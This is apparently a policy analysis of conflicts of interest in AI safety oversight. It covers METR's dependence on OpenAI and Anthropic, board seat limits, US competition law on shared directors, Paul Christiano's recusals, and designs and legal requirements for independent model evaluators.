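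**Willingness to criticise.** In May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

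OpenAI could also read the criticism from May, yet it cooperated with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and later chose METR as one of its embedded assessors. This is the best evidence that companies don't automatically punish a tough evaluator. But it comes from an unusual year. Anthropic says that companies that signed a White House accord had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Shutting out the best-known one would therefore have been embarrassing. METR's published work also doesn't show which companies never invited it or which criticisms it decided not to make.

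METR's own statements are evidence on the other side. In May it said that relationships with companies had affected its decisions, and Bot Mutiny reports that in November METR said criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR lists 15 evaluation reports. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. Losing either of its two main partners would seriously harm its work on unreleased models.

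**Publication terms.** Anthropic could veto publication of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. In November, METR was free to say when material was missing, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. The difference probably has more to do with what METR had seen than with Anthropic's attitude, since the October review covered one internal report, which involves fewer secrets than the eleven weeks of research data behind the November one. Better access can therefore mean that a larger share of the evidence is withheld from the public.

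This weakens DeAngelo's argument, which relies on people eventually finding out that an evaluator was too lenient. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, makes a similar point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). A lenient evaluator may look the same as a rigorous one for years if both publish only their conclusions. When evaluators also publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which are competent and tough, and companies find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

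Clients outside the AI industry might protect an evaluator better than more clients within it. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. A bank that hires Accenture has little reason to care whether the firm was hard on an AI developer, but it might well leave if Accenture had covered up a danger. In the model, g is then close to zero while f stays high. Outside clients are no guarantee, though. Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients in many industries and still collapsed over its work for one of them, Enron.

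## Seat limits, competition law, recusal and other safeguards

Companies, investors and lawmakers were restricting how many and which boards a person could join long before AI companies needed safety overseers. Seat limits leave directors enough time for each board, competition law stops one person from serving on the boards of rival companies, and recusal keeps people out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest. These rules mostly apply to directors and officials, so evaluators need other safeguards.

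### Limits on board seats

In the United States, seat limits come mainly from shareholders and their advisers. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser that recommends how investors should vote, opposes directors who sit on more than five public company boards, according to Weil's *ISS Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart August 2026* (2026). ISS's *United States Proxy Voting Guidelines* limit the chief executive of a public company to two boards besides their own.

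Article 91 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive limits how many board seats a director of a significant bank can hold. Several seats within one corporate group count as one, and a supervisor can allow one extra non-executive seat.

| Source of the limit | Most seats for an outside director | Most seats for a serving executive | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISS | Five public boards | A chief executive's own board plus two | Advice to shareholders |
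| Vanguard, 2025 policy | Four public boards | Two public boards in total | Possible vote against the director |
| EU law on significant banks | Four non-executive seats | One executive and two non-executive seats | Legally binding |

Vanguard, one of the world's largest investment firms, has been loosening its policy on how many board seats a director can hold. According to Cooley's *Vanguard’s Updated Voting Policies*, Vanguard now says it "may" vote against a director over the limit, where it used to say "will". Alliance Advisors report that the 2026 version also dropped detailed factors that would count against a director in an election. Vanguard's *U.S. Regional Brief* describes a Netflix director whose number of board seats had raised concerns in 2025. Vanguard's funds supported the director anyway, partly because the director's responsibilities elsewhere had recently changed.

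Most large US companies also have their own policies on how many boards a director may sit on. In 2025, 86% of S&P 500 companies disclosed one, up from 68% in 2020, according to Tonello's *The Evolution of Overboarding Policies*. In the Russell 3000, a broader index, the share rose from 44% to 58%. More than half of the companies with a policy allowed no more than three additional boards. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis put the Russell 3000 figure at 75%, according to Morrison's *Data Reflects Sensitivity to Director Over-Commitments* (2026). The two Russell 3000 figures probably differ because they use different definitions of a policy.

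Directors who exceed investors' limits rarely lose their seats. ISS-Corporate's *2025 U.S. Governance Post-Season Review* (2025) found that investors had become more tolerant, with median support for directors on five boards rising 4.9% in a year.

The number of seats is also only a rough measure of the time they take. At the 2011 average of 228 hours per seat, the five boards that ISS accepts would take 1,140 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. A chief executive with two outside seats would need 456 hours on top of a full-time job. ISS's limit is also looser than the three-seat cutoff at which studies most consistently found lower company performance. Tonello adds that the time a seat takes depends on the director's role, the complexity of the company and whether it is in a crisis.

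These limits would hardly affect the people who oversee AI companies. Even after Anthropic lists its shares, Narasimhan's seat there would be only one of the two outside board seats that ISS allows a chief executive. None of the four posts in Kolter's biography is on a public company's board, so none counts towards ISS's limit. The European bank rule has a similar gap because it excludes seats at organisations without mainly commercial aims. The same rule applied to AI might exclude the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the company's safety committee.

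A limit based on hours would fit better than one based on board seats. The European Central Bank, which approves directors of the largest banks, asks how much time candidates expect to give each post. An AI company could ask members of its safety committee to list all their work, paid or not, and to promise a minimum number of hours. People may underestimate how long their other jobs take, but even a rough estimate would reveal commitments that a seat count misses.

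Neither kind of limit helps when a crisis elsewhere suddenly takes up a member's time. A committee could agree in advance who would take over that member's work. Anthropic's committee has only two members, so adding a third would probably help more than a stricter limit on outside seats.

The main drawback of any seat limit is that it excludes qualified people. This is a bigger problem in AI than in most industries because so few people can judge a frontier model's safety tests. A strict limit makes most sense for members whose skills are easy to find in other people.

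### What competition law forbids

Section 8 of the US Clayton Act of 1914 bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) explains that it applies to companies with assets above a threshold, which was $51.4 million for 2025. The law exempts companies whose competing sales are very small, such as less than $5.14 million or 2% of a company's sales. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement with the Justice Department, adjusts the dollar figures every year.

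Sharing a director breaks this law even if nobody can show that it harmed competition. The usual remedy is for the director to resign from one of the boards. The law is meant to stop rivals from colluding, but it also prevents a director from dividing time between two AI developers or bringing lax practices from one to the other.

Sources disagree about whether section 8 covers companies that aren't listed on a stock market. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, wrote that it doesn't. Miles and colleagues apply it to private companies too. Their reading better fits the text, which refers to "corporations" without requiring a listing.

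The law's reach is less certain for the unusual safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Does section 8 cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| One person on the boards of OpenAI Group and Anthropic | Yes |
| One person on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic | Unsettled |
| An Anthropic trustee on a rival's board | Probably not, because a trustee is not a director or officer |
| A non-voting observer on one board who is a director of a rival | Doubtful, because the text names only directors and officers |
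| A director of one developer who works for a supplier of another | No, if the supplier doesn't compete with the director's company |
| An evaluator that tests rival developers | No |

The OpenAI Foundation is a difficult case because it is a nonprofit that controls a competitor of Anthropic. Some courts have refused to treat parent companies as competitors just because their subsidiaries compete. The federal appeals court that covers California instead considered how much control the parent had, though the Supreme Court later reversed its decision on other grounds. Under that test, the Foundation's control of OpenAI would count strongly against sharing a director with Anthropic.

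The law could also prevent AI companies from sharing a body like Anthropic's trust. In 1994 the Justice Department obtained a consent judgment on the theory that a labour union had violated section 8 because two of its members sat on the boards of competing airlines. If one safety trust chose different directors for several AI developers, and those directors acted on its behalf, enforcers could argue that the trust itself sat on all the boards. The trust's good intentions might not help, because the law doesn't require proof of harm.

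### How common shared directors are

Miles and colleagues used data from PitchBook, which sells information to investors, to look for shared directors at 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America. PitchBook identifies competitors through its own research, outside data and search-engine suggestions, such as the names that appear when someone types "Uber vs." The researchers treated two companies as competitors if PitchBook listed either as a competitor of the other.

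Researchers found 1,777 cases of one person sitting on two competitors' boards. They also counted investor links, in which two people from the same investment firm sit on the boards of competing companies.

| Companies | Shared a director with a competitor | Had an investor link to a competitor | Had either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 75,028 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| The 21,294 with at least five known board members | 8.1% | 9.9% | 13.4% |

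PitchBook's board records are incomplete, especially for start-ups, so the first row probably understates how common these links are. But the data also include advisers and observers, whom section 8 may not cover, and some parent companies and subsidiaries, which can legally share directors. The figures therefore don't show how many companies broke the law, only that shared directors are fairly common despite the ban. In information technology, for example, 9.5% of companies with at least five known board members shared a director with a competitor.

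AI companies have had several such conflicts. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI's nonprofit. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to invest in companies that used its technology. In a January 2025 report, the FTC flagged problems with a director sitting on both boards, evidently Hoffman, although he had left OpenAI's almost two years earlier.

A search for people with seats on two boards would miss Marc Andreessen's conflict, which came through his investment firm. In late 2023 he sat on Meta's board while the firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had money in OpenAI, Mistral and Character AI, which all competed with Meta. Meyer reported that the arrangement breached good governance principles but not the law.

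Adam D'Angelo stayed on OpenAI's board while running Quora, whose Poe product gives users access to several companies' chatbots. Sam Altman said D'Angelo recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave if the board ever thought it necessary. D'Angelo later joined OpenAI's safety committee, so the company evidently considered his conflict manageable.

The ban prevents AI companies from sharing a safety director, even a good one. Miles and colleagues accept that some emerging industries may have too few real experts, and that the benefits of sharing them could justify relaxing the rule. AI safety seems to fit that description, but the evidence on collusion is a strong reason for caution. One study they cite found that the probability of collusion between two companies rose from 1.2% to about 13% when the companies shared directors or officers. AI companies can get much of the benefit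 of a shared expert from an evaluator, who sees several companies' models without helping to run any of them.

### Christiano's recusals

Recusal lets a person keep two posts, but Paul Christiano left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. He worked there on evaluating frontier models. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* had named him among the first trustees in 2023. Before that, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

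When Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, he also became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. As a government adviser, he is recused from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

A government adviser who also helps to oversee OpenAI could favour it by being too hard on a rival's model. He could also carry what he learns about a rival's unreleased model into meetings at OpenAI. The broader recusal prevents both problems by keeping him out of every evaluation, but the government loses his judgement on the work for which he was most useful.

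The agency can't easily absorb the loss. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the agency gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has lost staff, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

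Christiano's move took expertise from the government to OpenAI's committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In November he said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security was better. He was still on the committee then and was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

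The effect of his move on public safety depends on which body makes better use of him. The committee can delay an OpenAI release, while the agency tests models from across the industry but has no publicly known power to stop a release. His move could therefore make OpenAI safer but weaken the government's check on its competitors.

It isn't clear whether Christiano still advises the government. The Foundation's announcement described him as a current adviser, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* said he had "served" at the agency. If he has left, the recusals no longer matter, and the government has also lost his expertise on the matters they didn't cover.

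Recusal also doesn't remove Christiano's knowledge of how the agency tests models, which could help OpenAI prepare for those tests even if he never discusses a particular one. The Foundation's announcement mentions no matching recusal at OpenAI, for example from discussions of how the company deals with government testers. He also has a tie to METR, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, which began as a team at the Alignment Research Center.

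Recusal may be unworkable for directors with commercial interests in AI. The corporate governance expert Nell Minow told Meyer that recusal was unlikely to resolve such conflicts, because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy." A director who stepped out whenever a competitor's interests were at stake might miss most of the important discussions. On a small safety committee, frequent recusals could leave only one person to decide.

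### Designs for evaluators

Evaluators can share clients in ways that preserve more time and independence. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Problem it reduces | Main cost | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate team for each company | Leaks and the spread of lax habits | More staff, less shared knowledge | Indirect, from audit offices |
| Reserved hours | Rushed work when several models arrive together | Spare staff in quiet periods | Good evidence that time matters, but no test of the design itself |
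| A second evaluator with different methods | The same blind spot at every company | More computing power and company staff time | Clear logic, few measurements |
| Rotation | Too much trust or dependence | Time to learn about each new company | Mixed, from auditing |
| Pooled incident reports | Companies repeating each other's mistakes | Less secrecy | Individual cases |

Separate teams make it harder for secrets to pass between companies, and METR already limits which of its staff can see an unreleased model's output. In Mohliver's study, separation also seems to have kept backdating from spreading between audit offices in different cities. But teams that share an office and a manager may be more like a single audit office, so separating them may not stop bad practices from spreading.

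Complete separation would also remove the main advantage of a shared evaluator. To write its report on four companies, METR needed someone who had seen the evidence from all of them. A reasonable compromise is for separate teams to do the testing while one or two senior people read all their findings. Those people should have no clients of their own, or they will be the first to run short of time.

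Reserved hours guarantee each company a certain amount of staff time. The evaluator would need 16 staff instead of eight to fully evaluate each model in the earlier example, where four companies' models arrive in the same three weeks. If each company released four models a year, evaluating them all would take only about 23% of the larger team's time.

Companies would have to pay for the rest, or the evaluator would have to fill it with work it can interrupt, such as building new tests. That is expensive, but the patent examiners' results are a strong reason to do it. The contract should reserve the time of named senior staff, since an evaluator could otherwise keep its promise by sending beginners.

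A second evaluator with different methods competes with the shared evaluator for a company's computing power and staff. Companies could limit this competition by using the second evaluator only for their most capable models, or for the dangers that the shared evaluator's tests cover least well.

Auditing provides the best evidence on rotation. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. EU law generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. These rules have different effects because a new partner inherits the firm's existing team and records, while a new firm has to start without them.

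Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors in China required more corrections to the accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. Partners may be more careful when they know someone else will soon examine their work, and the successor may notice problems the previous partner had come to accept.

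Changing the whole audit firm looks less helpful. Italy required companies to do so every nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new audit firms there worked about 17% more hours than normal in the first year, yet the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later.

Three years is a long time in AI, and a developer may release many models before a new evaluator understands its systems. Qualified evaluators are also so scarce that rotation might just move the same organisations around the same companies. Rotating the person who leads each evaluation would bring in a fresh view with less disruption, if the evaluator is large enough to have a second person of similar skill.

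Pooled incident reports spread lessons without requiring anyone to work for several companies. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation, removed identifying details, and published lessons for other crews.

In July 2026, Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's incident because OpenAI had made it public. A confidential pool of incident reports would also include near misses that companies don't want to publish, and even evaluators with only one client could read about them.

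A pool needs to record both what went wrong and what happened to the company afterwards, because Kedia and colleagues' results suggest that news of unpunished misconduct can encourage others to copy it.

### What the law requires of outside evaluation

Companies can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause the most serious harm, signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own tests, and to give evaluators adequate time and access.

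Under the code's two main exceptions, a signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a company from outside testing, which strengthens the case for letting companies share evaluators.

Under the code, an independent evaluator must not depend financially or operationally on the company it is examining, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. These requirements don't stop an evaluator from working for that company's rivals or limit how many clients it can have.

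California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by reporting that they used none. The law doesn't require developers to disclose how many other companies an evaluator serves or how many hours the evaluator spent on the model.

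The same law could be the start of an incident pool. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and from 2027 the office will publish anonymous summaries each year. Annual summaries are too slow to stop a fault like the one in Irregular's tests from affecting other companies, but evaluators could use them to see which problems recur.

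At the federal level, leading AI companies joined a voluntary safety pact in September 2026. ABC News reports that the government hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.
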